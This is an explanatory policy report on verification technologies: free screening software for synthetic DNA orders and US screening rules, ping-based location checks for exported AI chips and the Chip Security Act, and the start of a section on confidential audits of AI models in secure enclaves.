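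Experiments disagree on whether learning about technical fixes for climate change makes people less willing to cut emissions. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) had some of 984 American adults read about carbon removal. Reading about machines that capture carbon from the air, or about burning plants and burying the emissions, made climate change seem less threatening, which in turn lowered support for policies to cut emissions. Reading about reforestation did not have this effect. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) found the opposite for solar geoengineering. They told some of more than 650 people in Germany about spraying particles into the stratosphere, then let participants buy carbon offsets. Those told about the spraying bought more, apparently because it frightened them.

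The difference may arise because capturing carbon sounds like tidying up, while altering sunlight sounds like an emergency measure. Neither experiment tested governments or fuel companies, which largely determine emissions and have more to gain from delay than survey participants do. The argument that promises of such technologies weaken climate policy therefore rests more on the historical record than on the experiments. In 2019 McLaren and several colleagues proposed a safeguard that would not require abandoning carbon removal. Governments would set separate targets for cutting emissions and removing carbon, so that a failure to remove enough carbon could not excuse missing the target for emissions cuts.

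## Free screening software for DNA orders

Two non-profit projects, SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism, offer any company that makes DNA free software that checks orders for dangerous sequences. The software does not seem to have given people a reason to put off something harder, the way low-tar cigarettes did for smokers and perhaps governments, but it has not led to a general rule requiring these checks either. As of December 2026, American companies that sell only to privately funded customers can still decide whether to check their orders.

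### What DNA companies check

A biologist can order a gene by typing its sequence, a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, into a company's website. The company builds the DNA from chemicals and mails it. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop drugs, vaccines and crops. But the genomics institute JCVI points out that a terrorist who could build a virus from its published sequence would no longer need a sample of the virus.

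Companies therefore screen both the order and the customer. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes the usual procedure in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Software compares the order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens (organisms that cause disease). If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Most matches have an innocent explanation. Vaccine developers have good reasons to order pieces of dangerous viruses, and harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones.

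### What screening costs

The main expense in screening is staff time. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that companies can automate most of the work, but that each near-match takes a highly paid employee's time. She added that the price of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening them stays much the same. If screening costs $11.50 an order, for example, it adds 2.3 per cent to a $500 order and 11.5 per cent to a $100 one.

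False alarms account for much of this staff time, and the developers of SecureDNA say that the cost has deterred some companies from screening. Gammack adds that screening delays some orders and sometimes forces a company to turn away business, while a competitor that does not screen may win the sale. Customers also want to keep their sequences secret. A sequence may be the most valuable thing a biotechnology firm owns, so the firm will not want its supplier to send the order to an outside body for inspection.

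Free software removes only part of this cost. Suppose a company fills 20,000 orders a year and its software flags 2 per cent of them. Each flagged order takes two hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour. The other figures in this table are also invented, but they show how the costs might divide:

| Yearly cost | Paid software | Free software | Free software with 90% fewer alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
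| Software | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Reviewing flagged orders | $80,000 | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| Checking new customers | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Profit lost through delays | $40,000 | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $230,000 | $170,000 | $62,000 |
| Cost per order | $11.50 | $8.50 | $3.10 |

In this example, making the software more accurate saves nearly twice as much as making it free. The price of software was never the only problem, since the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's list of screening tools includes BLAST, the US government's standard program for comparing sequences, which is free.

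### How SecureDNA hides the order and the hazard list

SecureDNA's developers set out to reduce false alarms and protect secrets. Their hazard list contains pieces of dangerous sequences, along with variants they predict would work the same way. They leave out pieces that also match unrelated, harmless DNA. According to the MIT Media Lab, this makes screening accurate enough to run without human reviewers.

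The list has to stay secret, because an attacker could learn what to make from an entry for a newly recognised threat. The company's order has to stay secret too. SecureDNA therefore converts every sequence into a scrambled code and compares the codes. The scrambling uses a secret key, because if anyone could compute the codes, an attacker could run every known virus through the same procedure and find out which ones were on the list. SecureDNA divides the key among several servers so that no single server can do the scrambling alone.

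In a simplified example with small numbers, all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose the secret key is 7, split between two servers as 3 and 4, and the company's software has turned one piece of an order into the number 4.

1. The company picks a random number, say 5, and computes 4⁵, which leaves 12. It sends 12 to both servers.
2. The first server computes 12³, which leaves 3. The second computes 12⁴, which leaves 13.
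3. The company multiplies the replies, and 3 × 13 leaves 16. It then undoes its own random number by computing 16⁹, which leaves 8. (The power is 9 because powers of 4 repeat every eleven steps here, and 5 × 9 is one more than a multiple of 11.)

The company gets 8, the same answer as computing 4⁷ directly, without learning that the key is 7. The servers received only 12, which could have come from any piece of DNA because the company chose its number at random. A separate database holds every hazard in the same scrambled form. If 8 is in it, the order contains a hazard. If not, the database's operator has seen only a scrambled number it can't read. The real system uses numbers so large that nobody can work backwards to the key. Researchers hope to use related cryptography to inspect AI systems without seeing their weights.

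This protects secrets well, but when an order matches, somebody still has to decide whether that customer may have the DNA. The developers have tested how often the system raises false alarms by running it on 67 million base pairs (the paired letters of DNA) of synthesised sequences. So far only the developers claim that it needs no human reviewers, and a buyer of screening software would want an outside body to check that claim.

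### The Common Mechanism and the question of who uses it

The Common Mechanism is open-source screening software from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation. DNA synthesis companies can run it on their own computers, so they do not have to send their orders elsewhere. It looks for known sequences of concern, finds the organism that each order matches best, and checks whether that organism is a regulated pathogen (Wheeler et al., 2024, *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening*). It also recognises benign genes, which lets it clear some matches that would otherwise go to a reviewer.

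A company that wants to know exactly why an order was flagged as suspicious can read the Common Mechanism's code, while SecureDNA can screen for a new threat without revealing what it is. IBBIS also provides material to help companies check their customers, which SecureDNA's cryptography cannot do.

Both tools are free to companies, but much less is known about how many companies use them. The Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding Gene Synthesis* reports that IBBIS launched the Common Mechanism in May 2024 and that it now appears on major lists of screening tools. Those listings make it easy to find but don't show that companies rely on it. Asimov's *SecureDNA Scanner* describes one adopter, a firm that sells DNA design software and has built SecureDNA's check into its product.

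Figures for screening of any kind are also incomplete. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members follow a common screening protocol, has long said that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. That figure doesn't show how many smaller companies screen. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, so they presumably think the share is lower now. They also want 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, campaigns for screening, and one of the three previously led work on the Common Mechanism.

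Free software also needs someone to pay for its upkeep. In October 2025, a study in *Science* found that screening software could miss some protein sequences that AI tools had redesigned. Companies improved their software before the study appeared. The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* concludes that a tool that passes a test today may not be adequate in a year, and that someone has to fund updates and make sure suppliers install them.

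### From voluntary guidelines to conditions on grants

American advisers were asking for screening long before either tool existed. In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the government issue guidelines, and the Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary ones in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, defended this approach because regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when the technology does. It recommended that the industry set its own standards and the government encourage good behaviour.

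By 2019 Gronvall was proposing a firmer rule that would require everyone with federal research funding to buy from companies that followed the guidelines. Screening would then attract customers instead of driving them away. President Biden's executive order on AI adopted this idea in October 2023. Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI* quotes the government's explanation that making screening a condition of funding would create "powerful incentives", including to manage risks that AI might make worse.

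The resulting framework came out in April 2024, a few weeks before the Common Mechanism's launch. It let suppliers choose commercial, open-source or in-house software. From 26 April 2025, federally funded buyers were to use only suppliers that declared they followed the framework, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024), but nobody had to verify the declaration.

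Nine days after that date, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed with no new text. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, warned in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that such reversals between administrations could weaken companies' incentive to invest in screening, and urged Congress to write the requirement into law. Meanwhile the old framework's timetable kept running. On 13 October 2026, suppliers were due to start detecting sequences with dangerous functions, even if those sequences resembled nothing on a government list. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the guidance suppliers needed to do this had not appeared.

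### What is binding in December 2026

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stricter policy. People and institutions with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get past their checks. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

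These duties take effect in stages over 340 days, and the policy is not fully in force until October 2027. The policy also depends on NIST having the money to do its part. Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that the funding was certain, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of SecureDNA's founders, welcomed the policy but expected it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

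The other initiatives are weaker or unfinished. British guidance from October 2024 recommends that suppliers and their customers screen, but does not legally require it. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for companies selling in the EU once the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to it.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Legal force |
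|---|---|---|
| US policy of November 2026 | Buyers with federal life-science funding and, through them, their suppliers | Binding in stages, fully from October 2027 |
| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | DNA suppliers in general, however their customers are funded | Proposed |
| UK guidance of October 2024 | Suppliers and users | Voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act | Companies selling in the EU | Proposed |

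S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene-synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The bill would set penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, and its rules would replace voluntary federal guidelines, according to passages quoted in Fleetwood's *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*. California's legislature has considered similar requirements in Assembly Bill 1864.

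### Why free tools did not bring a mandate

Careful screening protects the public but gives a supplier's customers nothing extra for their money. A supplier that cares only about profit will therefore prefer not to screen, even at $3.10 an order. Free software does not remove that preference, but it allows a limited rule to get more suppliers to screen.

Suppose the company in the earlier example makes a profit of $20 an order before screening costs, or $400,000 a year, and would lose all its federally funded customers unless it screened everybody. Screening then pays if those customers bring in more profit than screening costs. Screening with paid software costs $230,000 in all, so federally funded customers must make up at least 57.5 per cent of orders. That minimum falls to 42.5 per cent with free software, and to 15.5 per cent with free software that raises few false alarms. A supplier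 with no federally funded customers still has no financial reason to screen, however cheap the software. NTI also concludes that a rule based on funding can narrow the gap between careful and careless firms but cannot close it.

Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to American buyers, even without an international agreement. Free tools should make this more likely, because a small company abroad can meet the standard without building its own software.

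Many of the main companies want a mandate, so their opposition does not explain the lack of one. Gammack asks Congress for enforceable rules because he thinks some competitor will eventually put revenue ahead of voluntary guidance. An open letter republished by HEAL Security also calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping, which it says many of the largest suppliers already do voluntarily. Like DuPont with CFCs, these companies want a rule that also binds their competitors. Established suppliers have already paid for screening, and a general rule would make the others pay too. The problems ahead that Hopkins lists include the danger that industry will shape the rules to suit itself, congressional gridlock, and the limits of agencies' legal powers.

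Free tools played little part in the public argument on either side. Hopkins traces the political momentum to national security concerns shared by both parties, industry support and biosecurity incidents. Gammack and the open letter cite unfair competition and the pace of technology, and Gammack says AI may make conventional screening less effective. The older case for voluntary guidelines relied on the slowness of regulation, not the availability of software. Wheeler et al. come closest to connecting free tools with regulation, since they present the Common Mechanism as a way to avoid the cost of developing tools and also call for international standards.

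The software may have had a greater effect on what the new policy could require. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory, must now refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. SecureDNA's developers had argued that human reviewers could never keep up with such machines. The White House could hardly have imposed this requirement if every near-match had taken hours of a specialist's time, though this is inferred from the policy's design and its drafters are not known to have said it.

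Congress could apply such a requirement to every buyer. NTI wants the sponsors of the two bills to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse and will have to be reintroduced.

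## Checking where exported AI chips are

Location verification means checking where an AI chip is after its sale. Exporters can refuse suspicious orders, but smugglers often buy through a firm that looks legitimate and move the chips later. In 2024, researchers proposed a cheap way to verify a chip's location, and in early December 2026 the US Congress was close to requiring either that method or an easier one for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

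### Chips that go missing after export

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips since 2022. Chips still reach China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia, according to C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade.

Epoch AI, a research institute, has collected evidence that chips are being smuggled on a large scale. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of AI chips between April and July 2025. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. Bloomberg's reporting suggested that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Megaspeed denies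 any wrongdoing. Nobody knows the total, and Nvidia maintains that diversion is insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

BIS has too few inspectors to visit every data centre that holds controlled chips, so knowing which ones to visit would help. Suppose there are 400 such sites abroad, ten of them have secretly sent their chips to China, and BIS can inspect 40 a year. If it chooses at random, it will catch one of the ten on average. If 50 sites fail a location check, including all ten, and BIS chooses its 40 at random from those, it will catch eight on average. But if the check is so unreliable that 200 sites fail it, BIS will catch only two.

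Officials also have to act on what they learn. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department did not add Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies until 23 November 2026, about a year later, so a lack of leads was probably not the only obstacle.

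### From a ping to a maximum distance

GPS often cannot locate a chip inside a data centre because its signals do not get through the walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. The signals are also easy to fake, with equipment that costs about $200. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in 2024, recommends timing how long a chip takes to reply to a message instead. No message can travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a few thousandths of a second must be fairly close to the sender.

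An unsigned technical outline with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors and explains how to set up such a system:

1. The operator rents "landmark" servers in known places, with more of them near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The landmarks send short messages, or pings, to one another. Since the operator knows the distances between them, this shows how delay relates to distance on the local networks.
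3. The chip's owner lets the landmarks' messages through the data centre's firewall.
4. The chip connects to a landmark and proves its identity.
5. Several landmarks ping the chip about 20 times each and keep the shortest round-trip time, because congestion can only lengthen a journey.
6. Each landmark converts its time into a maximum distance. This gives a circle around each landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.
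7. The operator repeats the test over hours or days and flags the chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

The fourth step uses attestation, a cryptographic statement by a chip that proves its identity or what software it is running. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate containing a matching public key. A landmark sends a random number, the chip transforms it with the secret key, and the landmark checks the result with the public key.

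In a toy version, all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. Suppose the chip's secret key is 7 and its public key is 3. The landmark sends 4. The chip computes 4⁷, which leaves 16, and sends back 16. The landmark computes 16³, which leaves 4, the number it sent. Real keys are so long that nobody can work out the secret one from the public one. The landmark also picks a new number each time, so a smuggler cannot record an old reply and play it back from a computer in Malaysia.

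The distance calculation is simple. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal had at most half that time for each leg, so the chip is no further away than

d = v × t / 2,

where v is the signal's speed. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which reduces the limit to 1,000.

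Suppose a buyer declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and Shanghai is about 3,800.

| Round trip to Singapore | Limit at light speed | Limit in fibre | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 600 km | 400 km | The chip is not in China |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | The chip is not in China |
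| 15 ms | 2,250 km | 1,500 km | The chip is not in China if the signal went by fibre |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | The chip could be in Malaysia or southern China |

The 10-millisecond reply does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, since Singapore and Jakarta are also within 1,000 kilometres. An official who only wants to know whether the chip has gone to China does not need that proof. A 30-millisecond reply isn't evidence of smuggling either, because a reply from a chip in Kuala Lumpur could take that long if it travelled by a roundabout route. Another landmark in Kuala Lumpur itself might show whether the chip is there.

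### Ways to defeat the check

Most tricks for hiding a computer's location make its replies slower. Routing traffic through another country adds distance, so the chip appears further from the landmark than it is. A smuggler could leave a computer in Malaysia to receive the pings, but it would have to forward each random number to the chip in China and wait for the answer. It could reply immediately only if it had a copy of the chip's secret key. The check therefore depends on how well the chip protects that key from being extracted.

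A smuggler could also try to make the connection unusually fast. Ordinary internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a distance limit based on fibre speed is often too loose to be useful. The outline therefore suggests a tighter limit, set from the second step's measurements so that about 95 per cent of the measured distances fall within it.

Suppose that ordinary traffic around Singapore covers only 100 kilometres of map distance per millisecond. Under the tighter limit, a 20-millisecond round trip would place a chip within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark, and the chip would pass the check. But a chip in Hainan could produce the same round-trip time over a nearly straight private cable. Few smugglers could arrange such a cable, though a government might. The looser fibre limit would allow for this by placing the chip within 2,000 kilometres, but it would also leave more legitimately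 located chips under suspicion.

Pings cannot locate chips that never connect to the internet, including those in data centres that operate offline for security. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University that puts accuracy at about 20 miles at best, so a chip near a border could be on either side. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them, a practice that Commerce began to restrict with a separate rule in November 2026.

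In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen conclude that the most robust and feasible approach would be to use pings and follow up leads with physical inspections. They expect this to help investigators and raise smugglers' costs. But they warn that its shortcomings, which they think have had too little attention, are significant enough to limit its net value.

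### What the network would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A worldwide network would probably cost more. If it needs 100 to 500 landmarks, and each costs $25,000 a year to rent, secure and maintain, the total is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $10 million to $50 million over four years. These inputs are rough assumptions, but experiments have used similar numbers of landmarks. One located computers in Europe to within 100 kilometres with 80 landmarks, and another achieved similar precision in the United States with 450.

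Much of the gap may come from the number of landmarks. Each costs $25,000 a year, so $1 million over four years pays for only ten. Ten might be enough to watch a few likely smuggling routes, and IAPS recommended starting with the narrower task of confirming that chips are not in restricted countries. But ten landmarks could not cover the world with the precision of those experiments.

CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and recommends a broader system, in which a single body would track where every chip is supposed to be, even after resale. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers, and inspectors would visit suspicious sites. As with DNA orders, the staff who investigate alarms may cost more than the technology that raises them. CSET still expects pings to be more cost-effective than inspections alone, especially as the number of chips grows.

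The highest of these figures, $12.5 million a year, comes to $12.50 per chip annually when spread over a million exported chips, each of which can sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Compliance cost is therefore a weak reason to oppose location verification, unless the investigations prove far more expensive than the servers.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version with seven colleagues from both parties on 15 May (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*).

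The bill became less demanding along the way. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the committee's text with the original:

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms required on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
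| Action after that assessment | Commerce "shall" require suitable mechanisms | Commerce "may" require them within a further two years |

If the March text became law in December 2026, exporters might not have to use basic mechanisms until December 2027, and stronger ones might come in December 2030 or never. These deadlines are maximums, so Commerce could move faster. Rehman assumes that industry lobbying lengthened them, which is plausible but unproven.

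Neither version of the bill made pings compulsory. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists three possible mechanisms in the original bill: export certificates, periodic check-ins with a server, and software that authenticates the chip. The committee's text offers about four options, including periodic on-site audits, and leaves the choice to Commerce. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that sworn statements from companies could also qualify. A company willing to smuggle chips would presumably also lie about them in a sworn statement.

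Rehman points out that if the owner of a data centre knows when an audit is coming, it can hide the evidence first, so at least some audits have to be random or at very short notice. The text requires only that audits be "periodic".

Choosing a single method early could lock in a poor one. CSET recommends letting each company choose a method during a trial period, after which BIS could require whichever worked best. But under the March text, Commerce could require nothing stronger even if the trial succeeded.

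The political obstacles fell quickly in late 2026. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that kept another chip bill out of the annual defence legislation. On 29 October, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the board. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said the scandal had won it more support among his colleagues.

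The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland. She reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to add the act and two related bills to the defence package. Negotiators had made minimal changes, her sources said, but had not yet released the final text. Congress still has to pass the package, as it has done every year for more than half a century.

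The scandal seems to have opened a policy window in Kingdon's sense, but a unanimous committee vote seven months earlier showed that the bill already had wide support. The technology helped make the bill credible because its sponsors could claim from the start that a workable method existed, although the method had been available since 2024 without leading to a law.

### What Nvidia said in public and in private

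In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

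Foster wants the bill to pass, so his unconfirmed recollection is weak evidence by itself. But he is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, and other evidence supports him. Independent experts told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available, and Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers had demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100 chips. In December 2025, three months before the association objected, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a program that helps customers monitor their chips. Nvidia confirmed that the program could indicate which country a chip was in.

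The association's statement may still have been partly true. Finding a cooperative customer's chips is easier than catching a smuggler, and nobody had tested pings on millions of chips whose owners had a reason to cheat. The association also represents companies whose chips may lack Nvidia's security features. But given Nvidia's product, "potentially infeasible" looks exaggerated for basic tracking. The earlier marginal-cost example showed why a firm that expects a tighter rule might play down a cheap way to comply with it.

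In 2026 Nvidia began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status to enrol in its tool, Fleet Intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, with Huang due to face Congress that week, Nvidia extended the requirement to cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI, known as "neoclouds", but gave no start date. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

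Customers install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software on their own servers, where it collects data about the hardware. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it supports cryptographic attestation on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on older Hopper chips such as the H100. Accounts differ on who receives the data. TecnoAndroid describes a cloud service that Nvidia runs. A TechCrunch report quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* says the software does not provide data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself.

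A smuggler who buys through a shell company will not install the program, so it works best for honest customers who want to prove where their chips are. The program could still expose a cloud company that had bought 10,000 chips and could account for only 6,000. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia the Blackwell servers that were reportedly found in Shanghai. If that customer had been required to show regularly that its chips were in Malaysia, someone might have noticed sooner.

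The timing suggests that Nvidia was trying to head off the bill, but the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee still cleared it for the defence package three days after the announcement. The announcement may still influence what the rule requires. If Commerce accepts Fleet Intelligence as an "inventory monitoring mechanism", Nvidia could comply largely by extending a product it already has, without any independent landmarks.

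### Objections from foreign buyers

Nvidia has to persuade customers abroad that its chips do not secretly serve the American government. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected backdoors, which are hidden ways around a system's security controls. Nvidia said its products had none and that no secret backdoor could be "good" (Taipei Times, 2025). Within days Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, confirmed that the administration was discussing changes to chips or their software to make the chips easier to track.

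A ping reveals which chip answered and roughly how far it is from the landmark, but nothing about the data the chip is processing. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but the passage it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch". A company could still install one voluntarily, and a later Congress could require one.

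A Malaysian company would have reason to suspect that tracking is a first step towards remote control. Foster intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting. IAPS also mentions disabling or slowing chips in the wrong place as a possible later use of location checks.

Sovereignty is harder to protect by technical means. Data centres in other countries would have to respond to regular location checks run for an American agency. CSET wants a third party to run the servers, mainly to avoid conflicts of interest, but BIS would certify that party, and a foreign government might see little difference between it and BIS. Owners of offline sites could choose on-site audits instead, though some governments will consider inspectors in a data centre more intrusive than remote checks.

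Customers who dislike tracking could buy Chinese chips, which the Act would not cover, though it is hard to say how many would. Nvidia's recent policy suggests that it expects most buyers to accept tracking, at least while its chips are scarce and partners get preferred access to them. A rule for all American exporters would prevent Nvidia's American rivals from attracting customers by selling chips without tracking.

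### Whether tracking leads to larger sales

Supporters also present location verification as a way to sell more chips. IAPS argued in 2024 that verification could reduce the need for export bans or licence requirements covering whole countries. The U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) includes a finding that security mechanisms may allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and "streamlined and larger shipments" to more international partners. A later draft circulated in the House kept that finding.

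People have used verification to argue for looser limits on sales to partner countries, but not on sales to China. A finding also imposes no legal duty. The provisions Rehman quotes direct Commerce to require mechanisms, collect reports and study improvements, but none guarantees a faster licence to a buyer whose chips pass the checks. A foreign data centre would accept tracking now in return for a benefit that Commerce could withhold.

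The largest recent relaxation of export controls had little to do with tracking. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, which Lau and colleagues attribute to months of lobbying by Huang. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence the same month, but there is no good evidence that it influenced the decision. Location checks would have been a poor argument for those sales, since the checks are meant to show that chips have stayed out of China. At most, they might show that a chip had moved from one Chinese site to another, and according to the outline, China's internet filtering and network layout should make locations there less precise.

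The US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, almost nine times as many as Fleet Intelligence covered in November. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China. Congress seems likely to adopt tracking along with tighter limits, because another bill in the defence package would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

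If Commerce did allow larger sales in exchange for tracking, the number of smuggled chips might not fall. Suppose officials will tolerate losing 2,000 chips a year from exports to one country. If smugglers take 10 per cent, officials can license 20,000. If tracking cuts the share to 2 per cent, they can license 100,000 and still lose 2,000. Honest buyers and Nvidia benefit greatly, but China receives as many smuggled chips as before. If the check misses some smuggling and the true share is 5 per cent, 5,000 chips go missing, two and a half times as many as before tracking. Officials might find the error while the quota was still small if they raised it in steps and sent inspectors to a random sample of sites that had passed the check.

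## Inspecting AI systems without exposing their secrets

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not whether somebody is using it to train a dangerous model. To find out, an inspector has to examine the model, the code or the data, which companies and governments badly want to keep secret. Engineers have therefore been developing confidential audits, which let inspectors answer agreed questions about an AI system without revealing its weights, data or code. In August 2026 Google announced a trial of such an audit on one of its commercial models.

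### What an inspection can give away

Developers mainly fear losing their models' weights, which cost a great deal to produce and take seconds to copy. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model solely to keep a test secret from the developer. Evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's servers instead, where the developer can read them. An inspection can also expose users' private conversations or a government's military work.

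Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a model trained on them can score well without being any safer. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. Suppose a model refuses 60 per cent of the dangerous requests it was not trained on and 95 per cent of those it was. If 40 per cent of the test questions have leaked into its training data, it will score 74 per cent. This can happen without cheating if the developer filters the training data carelessly. A company can promise not to record the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that promise.

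### How a confidential audit works

The most developed method uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave shuts down. The enclave also uses attestation, as chips do in location checks, but here the signed statement identifies the software the enclave is running by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.

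Trask and colleagues describe an audit that runs on PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a question, such as how often a model helps with requests about chemical weapons, and on who will receive the answer.
2. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each party sends the enclave a random number and gets back a signed fingerprint of its software. The random number shows that the reply is new. Each party compares the fingerprint with one it has worked out from the published code.
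4. If necessary, each party uploads a fake version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
5. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and the code that scores the answers.
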